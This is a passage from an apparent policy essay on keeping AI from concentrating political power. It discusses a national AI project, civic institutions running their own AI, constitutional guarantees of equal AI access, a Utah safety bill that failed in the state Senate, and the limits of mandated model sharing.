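A single national AI project could better protect its systems from theft and reduce the pressure to race, but it would concentrate the best AI in one place and leave no comparable developer to check its work. If a government insisted on such a project, Forethought would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to the project's systems.

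Stanger proposes that public libraries and other civic institutions run their own AI. She estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost up to $1.5 billion over three years. Their AI would probably be weaker than the best commercial systems. But in the vote-buying example with equal budgets, the opponents' AI only had to be about a third as effective as the faction's.

### Limits that a majority can repeal

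An ordinary law guaranteeing equal access to AI would have the same weakness as Canada's regional consent law, because a simple majority could repeal it. A faction with 51 of 100 votes could repeal the guarantee, build an exclusive lead in AI and use it to win the other 16 votes it needs for an amendment. The guarantee would have to be in the constitution, with at least the same threshold and delay as the provisions it protects.

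People in office can also stop limits from becoming law. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed making large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A committee of the state's lower house backed the bill without dissent, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House says it wants a single, light national standard, so its opposition doesn't show that it was protecting an AI advantage. But a faction with such an advantage could use the same influence to block limits on it.

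McMullan and Frazier think the American constitution's protection of free speech would probably stop a government from writing its own politics into a company's AI constitution. This protection would help a company resist a faction in office, but it wouldn't help the public if the company had chosen to support the faction.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed limits. It hopes others would resist, because they would lose information and influence. It also expects many would-be rulers to be opportunists, who might never try to seize power if doing so took a long fight over the rules. Finally, it appeals to the veil of ignorance, which would require leaders to agree on the limits before any of them was clearly ahead.

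Sharing is harder to reverse than a ban. If 50 legislatures have a capable system on their own computers, repealing the law requiring sharing doesn't remove their copies. But the faction can stop sharing new versions while it keeps improving its own AI, so the old copies might protect the constitution for only a few months.
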